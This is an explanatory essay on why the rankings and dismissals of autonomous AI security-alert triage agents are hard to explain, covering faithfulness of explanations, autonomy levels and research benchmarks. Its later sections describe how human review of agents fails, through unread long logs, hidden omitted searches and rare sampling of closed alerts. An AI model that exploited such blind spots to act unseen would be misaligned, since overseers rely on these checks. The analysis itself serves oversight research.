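# Why the Priorities of Autonomous AI Systems Are Hard to Explain, and How Their Reasons Can Be Recovered

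## Systems that rank findings and act on them

Organisations now use AI systems to sort findings, the problems that their other software detects, such as security alerts, flaws in programs and payments that look like fraud. Prioritisation means deciding which findings get attention first and which get none. Some systems only rank the findings for a person. Others also act on the ranking, passing some findings to a person (escalation) and closing the rest themselves (dismissal). The person responsible often cannot find out why one finding ranked above another. This opacity matters most when nobody checks the findings that the system closed.

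### More findings than people

The best-documented case is the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its monitoring software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, and security teams keep the patterns broad because narrow ones miss attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted 115 million network alerts over four years at a US supercomputing centre. A security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as an organisation keeping an outdated version of Java because an old system needs it.

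That centre runs an unusually open network, so its numbers won't transfer directly to a bank or a retailer. Industry surveys report smaller numbers but a similar pattern. The average organisation in a Ponemon Institute survey gets 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them and investigates 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). A security software vendor commissioned that survey. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by another vendor, estimates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts. Readers can check that estimate without trusting the sponsor, because 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts.

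Better detection helps less than one might expect because real attacks are rare. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) point to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by its accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it detects occurs. Suppose 100,000 alerts include ten from real attacks, the 0.01% rate that Yang and colleagues measured. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest still leaves analysts with about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false alarms.

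Banks have the same problem with suspicious payments. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, lists fraud detection among the jobs that financial firms already give to AI agents. Hospitals have the same problem with medical images when software marks more scans as possibly abnormal than the radiologists can read that day.

In all these settings, a low place in the queue can amount to a dismissal. If a team investigates 37% of its alerts in ranked order, nobody investigates an alert in the bottom half, just as if the system had deleted it.

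### Rules, trained models and agents

The simplest way to rank findings is with a fixed scoring rule, a formula written in advance. The crudest version sorts by severity alone. Ndichu and colleagues report broad agreement in the literature that this is inadequate because it ignores where the problem is. A serious flaw on a test machine may matter less than a moderate one on the payroll server. Common production systems therefore combine severity with the machine's importance and network exposure, and often with the user's recent behaviour and known traces of particular attackers. The same inputs always give the same score, and anyone who has the formula and the inputs can recalculate it.

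A trained model also outputs a score, but a computer derives its formula by fitting it to past examples. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a model that the security company Sophos uses for its customers' alerts. The model predicts what an analyst would do with a new alert. They built it from 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had sent about 162,000 on for investigation. Most of its distinctive inputs describe how analysts have treated similar alerts, both recently and over a longer period. If the score for malicious activity falls below a threshold, the system can close the alert before it reaches the analysts' queue. The remaining alerts go to the analysts in order of score, and each decision they make updates the inputs for the next alert.

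Over six months of live use, the system handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues chose inputs that an analyst can read, but the score depends on how analysts have treated past alerts, and that history keeps changing. An alert about an address can score high one week and an identical alert can score low the next because analysts have started treating that address as harmless.

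The rule and the trained model both work on inputs that a developer chose beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its own. An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore answer questions, write code and work through a problem in prose. A language model only produces text, so it needs tool calls to do anything else. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format (for example, a search for every event in the past hour that involves a certain address), and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it continues. The agent repeats this loop until it has enough information to decide or reaches a limit on the number of calls.

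*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that shows the process in isolation. Each agent starts from a single alert. It can search a network's recorded activity in four ways and look up the identities of the machines, and it decides what to search for and when to stop. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and justify its decision.

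ReAct, a common agent design that chooses each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of real attacks when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. This is a correlation, and some attacks may leave fewer records, but harmless alerts showed almost no such difference. The agents seem often to have treated an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it means only that one particular search found no records.

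Such agents are already on sale. Microsoft introduced one for suspicious emails in March 2025 and has since extended it to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, though support for many of these alerts is still in preview. The agent starts when an alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false alarms and leaves other incidents open for an analyst. In both cases, according to Microsoft, it attaches an explanation of its verdict.

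### Counting the mistakes

A system that sorts findings can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless finding that it treats as a real threat. A false negative is a real threat that it treats as harmless. (Security staff also use "false positive" for the original alert, when the monitoring software raised it over nothing.) Two ratios summarise how often each mistake happens:

- Precision is the share of escalated findings that are real threats: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
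- Recall is the share of real threats that the system escalates: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

The test by Tsegai and colleagues contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The best of five common agent designs escalated 134 of the 225 and dismissed the other 91, so its recall was 0.596. Almost all the alerts it escalated were from attacks, so its precision works out to about 0.99. An analyst who saw only the escalated alerts would have thought the agent excellent, because the 91 missed attacks were not among them.

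The agents in that test ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the miss rate of 40.4% doesn't show what current models can do. Even with GPT-4.1, the miss rate fell to 3.1% when one agent proposed a decision, a second challenged it and a third judged between them, with stricter evidence requirements for dismissing an alert. This design made more work for people, who received 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other designs.

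Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. A system that dismissed every alert at the supercomputing centre would be right 99.99% of the time and would miss every attack that the alerts could have revealed. (Even a perfect sorter would miss some: four of the eleven successful attacks in the period set off no network alert that could have exposed them, as Yang and colleagues found.)

The two mistakes also differ in their consequences. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) explain that a harmless alert left open waits for a human to review it, while a missed threat may leave an intruder at work. Their agent, which they tested on alerts from a large company, follows written instructions that a second process keeps revising. They accept a version of the instructions only if it catches every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version does, the alerts go back to people. On later alerts,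 recall stayed at 1.0 in three of four scenarios but dropped to 0.807 in the fourth, so perfect recall on past alerts does not guarantee it on new ones. Chen and colleagues want people to keep checking a sample of the alerts the agent closes. Without some such check, false negatives are hard to notice, because a dismissed attack sits among thousands of closed alerts that analysts have no reason to open, whereas they discover a false positive when they open the alert.

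### How much a system does alone

A system's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column below illustrates the levels with alert-queue examples that are not from the paper.

| Level | The person's role | In an alert queue |
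|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request | The system suggests an order and the analyst handles every alert |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Analyst and system divide the queue between them |
| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the system plans and acts | The system works through the queue and asks which servers matter most |
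| 4 | Approver: steps in only when the system is stuck or needs consent for an important action | The system prepares each dismissal and the analyst confirms it |
| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and switch the system off, nothing else | The system closes alerts on its own |

One common arrangement doesn't fit any of the levels. For example, a system might announce that it will close an alert in an hour unless somebody objects. It doesn't need the analyst's approval first, which level 4 requires, but the analyst can still stop a single closure without shutting everything down, which is impossible at level 5. The arrangement is closest to level 5, and is no different in practice when everyone is too busy to object.

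A system that closes alerts nobody will see is at level 5 for those alerts. The Sophos model does this with the alerts it removes before they reach the queue. Microsoft's agent resolves false alarms without asking, but it falls slightly short of level 5 because an analyst can later change the verdict. Both are more autonomous than most AI agents. As of March 2026, the DRCF described current deployments as mostly agents that need close supervision and handle a limited number of steps.

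Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and a crude system can have a lot. Since 2020, a router at the supercomputing centre has responded to some alerts by blocking the addresses involved, without human involvement or a language model. An operator can therefore infer very little about how a system reached its decision from the fact that it acts alone.

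### A queue of three findings

A small example makes the operator's difficulty concrete. It is invented, and simple enough to check by hand. An agent ranks three findings, each on a different machine in the same company, by this formula:

Priority = severity × (1 + exposure) + 3 × asset value

Severity runs from 0 to 10, like the official scores for software flaws. Asset value is the company's own rating of how much the machine matters. Exposure is 1 if the machine can be reached from the internet and 0 if not, so severity counts twice for an exposed machine. Severity and asset value come with the finding, but the agent has to look up exposure itself, with a tool call, before it can work out the priority.

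| Place | Finding | Severity | Exposure | Asset value | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 × 2 + 3 = 19 |
| 2 | C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 × 1 + 3 = 12 |

The operator's screen lists the findings in the order A, C, B, with the severity beside each one, but does not show the formula or the result of the lookup. She has time to deal with only two findings before her shift ends, and she cannot tell from the screen why B is last when it has the highest severity.

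## What it means to know why an item was ranked first

The operator who sees A, C, B on her screen wants the reason for that order, which could mean its cause, its justification or the record of how the agent arrived at it. The cause is the formula that produced the order, together with the numbers that went into it. The justification is what would make the order a good one, such as that attackers can reach an exposed machine straight from the internet. The process record shows that the agent looked up three machines, received three results and output a list.

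Having one of these does not supply the others, though it is easy to assume that it does. Suppose the operator obtains the agent's log. It contains the lookup for B and the result (not reachable from the internet), but not how the agent used that result. The agent could have ignored exposure and sorted by something else. Or suppose a colleague who has never seen the system defends the order by arguing that A is a severe flaw on an exposed machine, so it should come first. His argument is good, but it would be just as good if the system had put A first only because A arrived first. An engineer who has the formula and the inputs knows the cause and can recalculate B's 12, but she may not know whether doubling severity for exposed machines is sensible, or whether the agent's lookup failed twice before it worked.

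An explanation of a ranking can be correct even when the ranking is wrong. If the agent consulted an outdated inventory, and B's machine went online last week, "exposure was 0" is still the correct account of why B came last. That account would help someone find the mistake, while a good argument for the order would make it harder to find.

A common test for causes is to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) adopts a version of this test, in which a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, with the other causes fixed, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. B's exposure passes the test because setting it to 1 makes B's priority 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, which puts B first. The test doesn't require knowing how the system stores or processes exposure, just as a person can know that a knob controls the volume without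 understanding the circuit behind it.

### Opaque to whom?

The engineer and the operator are looking at the same ranking, but only the engineer knows why B is last. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. Knowing all of them is a demanding standard, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) raises the further difficulty that nobody can tell in advance which pieces of knowledge will turn out to be relevant. Vaassen's definition is easier to apply because it allows degrees. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, so an operator may understand most of a queue but not the rest.

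Her position includes her access, her skill and her time. An explanation that takes twenty minutes to read is of little use to someone who has ten minutes for each alert.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and workings of learned models. The invented queue shows how these sources differ.

Nearly all of the operator's trouble comes from secrecy. The screen leaves out facts that would fit in two extra columns and a line of text. The vendor may be protecting a trade secret, or a designer may have wanted a tidy screen. The operator lacks the same facts in either case, but the designer will be easier to persuade to add them.

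The arithmetic takes little skill, but choosing the inputs takes more. For example, someone has to decide whether a machine counts as "reachable from the internet" if staff can connect to it only through the company's remote-access service. A network engineer would know the answer or where to find it, but a new analyst may not realise that there is anything to decide.

Suppose the vendor replaces the one-line formula with a large model fitted to a million past alerts, and the screen still lists A, C, B. Even if the vendor published the whole model and the operator took a course in machine learning, the model would be too large for her to check the ranking by hand. She would need someone to produce a simplified account of what the model did. Such an account is a poor substitute for a formula short enough to print, because an explanation tool only estimates what the formula shows exactly.

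*Solving the Black Box Problem* argues that different people need different elements of a system explained, so even full disclosure would not serve everyone equally. The operator wants to know which number put B last. Whoever maintains the inventory needs the time and source of the lookup, and the manager who is accountable for missed attacks needs to know why exposure should double severity.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

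A simplified account leaves things out, and what remains may not be true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the decision, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers had often conflated the two.

Suppose the operator's screen shows the note "B is last because its machine matters little to the business." She knows the machine, agrees that it matters little, and moves on. The note is plausible but wrong, because all three machines have an asset value of 1, so asset value cannot have put B below the others. "B is last because its machine cannot be reached from the internet" is faithful, but she may well like it less, since B's severity of 9 still looks alarming.

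An explanation can be faithful without being a good argument for the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which faithfulness concerns the model's own decision-making, not the correct argument for solving the task. A system can reach the right answer in a way no expert would endorse, and a faithful explanation has to describe how the system actually reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better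 decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two, and writes that designing reliable measures for all three is still a challenge.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and will go wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to establish for which tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough. A security team might then rely on a method for suspicious emails but not for unusual logins.

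Their worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The equivalent in an alert queue would be an attack wrongly dismissed with a plausible note, which might keep an analyst who came across the alert from investigating.

### First rather than what?

An explanation can be faithful and still fail to answer the question. The right answer to "Why is A first?" depends on what the person expected to see in first place, even though the question mentions only A. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, calls the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning,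 because being hot would explain that equally well.

In the queue, A has two possible foils:

- Why A rather than C? Both machines are exposed and have the same asset value, so the difference is severity, 8 against 5.
- Why A rather than B? B is more severe, so severity counted against A. The difference is exposure, which doubled A's severity and not B's.

"A is a severe flaw on an exposed machine" is true, and it covers both cases after a fashion. But an operator who expected B to be first would conclude from it that severity helped A to beat B. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives a rule that avoids this: name a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. (A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes. People often confuse it with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would lead to a different outcome, as *Contrastive Explanations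 That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out.)

Contrastive answers are short because they leave out whatever the two items share, such as the asset value here. But the number of possible questions grows quickly, from three pairs for three findings to about 9.4 million for the 4,330 alerts that an average organisation receives in a day, on the survey figure given earlier. A system therefore has to guess the foil or let the operator choose it. People tend to ask about close rivals, and *Contrastive Explanation* gives the example that "why a crow rather than a magpie?" is a likelier question than "why a crow rather than an emu?". The operator here, though, is asking about B, at the far end of the list, because she expected the most severe finding to lead. Comparing each finding only with its neighbour, as the crow example might suggest, would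 not answer her question.

### Two systems, one order

Suppose a rival vendor's system gives the same operator the same list without calculating any priorities. It puts every finding on an exposed machine above every finding on an unexposed one, then sorts each group by severity. A and C are exposed, with severities of 8 and 5, and B is not, so the order is again A, C, B. The operator can't tell from the screen whether this rule or the formula produced the list, but the two can give different orders when the queue changes.

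| What changes | Order under the formula | Order under the two-group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| A new finding D arrives: severity 2, exposed, asset value 1 (priority 7) | A, C, B, D | A, C, D, B |
| The company corrects B's asset value from 1 to 5 (priority 24) | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| An attacker sets off 50 trivial findings: severity 1, exposed, asset value 1 (priority 5 each) | A, C, B, then the 50 | A, C, the 50, then B |

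In D's case, little is at stake unless the operator runs out of time before reaching B. The correction to B's asset value is more worrying. If B's machine turns out to run the payroll and somebody corrects the inventory, B's rank doesn't change under the two-group rule, but a team that believed it knew the formula would assume the problem was solved. The attacker benefits most from the difference between the formula and the two-group rule, because under the rule anyone who can trigger trivial alerts on exposed machines can push B as far down the list as they like.

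If the operator has only these three findings, just once, and wants to know which two to handle, she doesn't need to know which rule produced the list. She also doesn't need to know this if she has time to read every finding. Some differences between rules never affect a ranking. A system that doubled every priority, to 38, 26 and 24, would put any set of findings in the same order as the original formula. Even that difference would matter if another program closed every finding with a priority below 15, because it would close C and B under the original formula and nothing under the doubled one.

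Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They state this assumption without arguing for it. It fails for the three findings here, which the formula and the two-group rule rank the same way by different reasoning. It holds up better across all possible findings, where the two give different rankings, but nobody can check them all. Fitting all of a system's past rankings is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, since a wrong one may fit them too. Better evidence comes from cases where rival explanations predict different rankings, and finding those cases requires thinking of the rivals first.

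### People cannot always explain themselves either

A supervisor who sees only the ranked list would be no better off if an experienced analyst, rather than either system, had sorted the queue by hand. The supervisor can ask the analyst for a reason, but it may be the wrong one. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Vaassen summarises, conclude that people who demand full transparency from AI hold it to a higher standard than they apply to human decision-makers. A rejected job applicant has to accept a reason such as "the references were unconvincing", and nobody asks how the hiring committee's brains work.

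Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases drawn from real alarms there. The analysts had their usual tools and half an hour to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). They explained 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) matched the actual root cause.

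The gap between classifying an alarm correctly and explaining it was widest for an alarm about traffic from the company's own developers, which a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts classified it correctly, but only one could explain it. Some of the others confirmed that it had just felt normal. The analysts did much better on alarms from a scheduled security scan. All 12 classified these correctly and eight could explain them, helped by a database that identified the scanning machine. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. Many analysts blamed missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. They had access to it but lacked the time and search skill to find it.

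The 39% figure mostly measures whether analysts could justify their decisions, and is weaker evidence of whether they knew what caused them. Moosmann and colleagues scored each explanation against what had set off the alarm, not against the analyst's own thinking. They rejected "everything is normal" as uninformative, though it could be a faithful account of why an analyst dismissed an alarm. The analysts also had only about five minutes per case, and some may have understood more than they managed to write. The study covers one centre, and Moosmann and colleagues do not generalise from it.

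*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic source on self-knowledge. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

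Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their judgements and instead report whatever seems a likely cause. These reports sound plausible, but they are faithful only when the likely cause is the real one. The experiments were not a fair sample of everyday decisions, since Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they thought people would be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision process, while introspection is about the process itself. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know the cause.

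People do much better when the relevant considerations are laid out in front of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. For each person they then calculated the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The choosers also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. (Researchers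 have run similar tests on language models: *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports some success, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether such success requires introspection.)

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An analyst who ranked A above B because A's machine was exposed could probably say so. If she did it because A happened to be at the top of the screen, she probably could not tell us that and would give some other reason in good faith.

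The objection has some force. A company that accepts "it felt normal" from an analyst has no good ground for rejecting a ranking system merely because nobody can recite its learned numbers. But Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Vaassen cites on the other side, think a stricter standard for machines is justified, and scale is one reason to agree with them. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that people can question and appeal against a flawed human judgement, whereas a biased algorithm may repeat its error across millions of decisions a day. The Sophos model described earlier closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months, and one bad association in such a model can affect every similar alert. Human errors vary more from person to person. In the field study, three of the 12 analysts misjudged an alarm about a machine trying to contact an attacker's server. Nine of the 11 colleagues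 each of them could have asked had judged it correctly, so a second opinion would probably have been right, whereas asking the same model again would probably produce the same mistake.

Engineers can run experiments on a machine that nobody can run on a person. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from many shoppers' choices, because no shopper could judge the stockings a second time without being influenced by the first. An engineer can give a ranking system the same three findings again, change only B's exposure, and see whether B's rank changes. This works only if someone kept the original inputs and the same version of the system. It is harder with an agent, which may run different searches the second time.

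A hidden error does more harm in an AI system than in a human analyst's work because the system operates at a larger scale. It is also easier to find, because the system can be rerun. The failings of human analysts are therefore a poor reason not to look for such errors. But only someone with access to the system can rerun it. An operator who sees only the ranked list will find the system harder to question than an analyst, who can answer her questions.

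## Why independence makes decisions harder to reconstruct

If the formula that ranked A, C and B ran unattended overnight, an engineer could still work out why B came last. But there is a serious argument that reasons become harder to recover as a system does more by itself. Some of the argument's six premises apply to any complicated system, and others only to systems that nobody watches.

### Many steps, each shaped by earlier ones

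Unlike a formula, which produces a ranking in a single calculation, an agent makes a series of small decisions, each of which affects what it does next. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which one early decision causes the failure. Tracing such runs by hand takes too much work to be routine.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and counted the eleventh instead, and at step 19 the system answered five when the right answer was six. Someone tracing the wrong answer back would see nothing odd at step 19, which only passes on an earlier result. To find the mistake, they have to go back to step 16 and compare it with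 the table from step 12.

Deng and colleagues look for the decisive error, which they define as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Their method uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier results. It found the exact step in at most 52.7% of 184 failed runs, the best result among the eight methods they compared.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) test a tool that learns from failed runs in which someone has already marked the decisive step. It found the exact step in 90.86% of runs where researchers had planted the error, but in only 27.06% of one set of runs that had gone wrong on their own. Length explains part of the gap, since the runs with planted errors averaged about six steps and the others about 27. But planted errors also seem easy to recognise. The tool still found 86.75% of them after the researchers masked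 the words that carried the content, so it can't have depended much on what each step was about.

All these tests start from a run that is known to have failed. An operator who wonders about a ranking has a harder task in one respect, because she usually doesn't know whether anything went wrong. But investigating a single alert may take only a few steps, which makes her task easier. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, ReAct could make at most five tool calls, and an analyst can read five searches. The number of steps matters more for an agent that works through a whole queue for hours and carries over what it learned from one alert to the next.

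### The system chooses its own evidence

Anyone who has the formula knows in advance which facts count, but an agent decides what to look up, so a fact it never looked for can also affect the ranking. If the agent in the invented queue had skipped the exposure lookup and treated all three machines as unreachable from the internet, B would have come first with a priority of 12, followed by A with 11 and C with 8. The log would contain no error message, because the agent never attempted the lookup.

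The test by Tsegai and colleagues, called ALERT-BENCH, includes this choice, whereas some earlier tests supplied selected evidence along with the alert. Its recorded network activity covers four days and an attack in several stages. The five designs all used the same model:

- Direct-Prompt makes a few searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the result of the last.
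- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification writes itself checking questions, answers them and then revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best but still missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification did worst, missing 70.2%. When none of their searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, and Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0%. The effect also grew as empty results accumulated within an investigation. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

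A comparison between Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the searches mattered more than the judgement. Both designs found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and of these Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. They judged about equally well when they had records, but ReAct ended up with none much more often. The designs also missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one design, but only 32 by all five. Every design had the same model and could search the same data, so someone who knew only the model and the data could not have predicted which attacks a given design would miss.

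However, in 391 of the 602 attacks missed across the five designs, the agent had found at least one record and dismissed the alert anyway, so empty searches do not account for most of the errors.

The log contains every search, so a reviewer can see what the agent looked for. To work out what it left out, the reviewer has to know which searches a good investigation would have included. A compulsory list of searches would make omissions obvious, but it would also reduce the agent's freedom to follow an unusual alert. That freedom is the main reason for using an agent instead of a fixed procedure.

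### Nobody complains about a closed alert

An analyst who gets a false alarm has reason to complain and ask why the system raised it. But a wrongly closed alert usually goes unnoticed, so nobody asks why the system closed it, even if a log records the reason.

The five agent designs did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody reopens a dismissed alert. Depending on the design, agents made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation. Four of the five also made fewer successful searches before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92, compared with 1.24 before an escalation. In those four designs, dismissed alerts therefore had less evidence on file than escalated ones.

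Two of the designs reviewed their own decisions, which might have made up for the missing complaints. Tsegai and colleagues counted what the reviews changed:

| Design | Decisions changed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 | 25 | 132 |

The Self-Refine review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65. The Chain-of-Verification review changed 79 planned escalations to dismissals, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67.

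In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record. Reversing a verdict without new evidence makes the decision harder to reconstruct as well as less accurate. The log then contains two opposite verdicts based on the same evidence, so a reader cannot explain either one from the evidence alone.

People could instead check a random sample of closed alerts. That would have worked in this test because errors were common. Direct-Prompt closed about 1,110 alerts, 91 of them attacks, so a random sample of 50 would have contained about four attacks. Random checks would work much less well on a real network. In the earlier illustration of ten attacks among 100,000 alerts, if the system wrongly closed four of those attacks, someone who checked 1,000 closed alerts at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Checking the most doubtful closures first improves the odds. In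 the test, 211 of the 1,148 alerts that the five designs closed without finding a single record were attacks.

### Too much to read

Suppose an agent handles all 4,330 alerts that an average organisation gets in a day, and that a person needs only two minutes to read the record of each. Reading all the records would take 144 hours, or 18 eight-hour shifts, but the average team has seven people.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and similar facilities where a computer had taken over most of the control and a person supervised it, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The computer decides faster than the person and uses more factors, so the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the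 computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the supervisor has no sound basis for overruling it.

She concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with it will be "unable to trace back through the system's decision sequence".

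Recent experiments suggest that people struggle to review even one long record. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed a long list of an agent's actions. Summaries shortened the list but could hide the errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that a display designed to help people find mistakes improved their confidence more than their accuracy. It also cites interviews with 17 software developers, who mostly spot-checked their agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

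The volume of decisions hides reasons less than these results might suggest. Someone investigating a break-in needs the record of one alert, or perhaps a few dozen, and can spend a day on it. But volume does prevent people from noticing that a particular decision needs explaining. This problem predates agents, since security teams were already leaving most of their alerts uninvestigated. Volume also matters very little when one short rule accounts for every decision, because anyone who knows the formula can understand one decision without reading the others.

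### A scattered record

Agents often have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work, and they can pass part of a job to other agents. Suppose the agent that ranks the queue asks a second agent whether B's machine can be reached from the internet. The second agent answers from a note that another agent saved in March instead of looking it up. The ranking agent's log contains only the answer "not reachable". The reason for B's place in the queue is in the note, and an engineer who reads only the ranking agent's log won't learn that the note exists.

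Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that most explanation methods can explain isolated steps but not responsibility across a whole run, because researchers designed them for models that turn one input into one output. Agents can also repeat one another's errors. Duan and colleagues describe a case in which one agent repeats another's false claim, and a reader has to work out which agent made it first. Even Deng and colleagues' method named the wrong agent in at least 27.7% of the 184 failed runs.

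Engineers can avoid the scattering by making every agent write to one shared record and dating each note in the memory. Delegation may even help, because an agent that hands over a job has to put its request in writing. But a single record brings back the problem of length. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agent runs as trees of closely linked operations, and warns that a longer record can bury the relevant evidence under redundant detail.

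### People forget how to do the work

A system can become more opaque without changing if the people around it lose knowledge, because opacity depends partly on what a person knows. Bainbridge argued that automation causes this loss, since operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they forget what they don't use. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

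Operators' attention also fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

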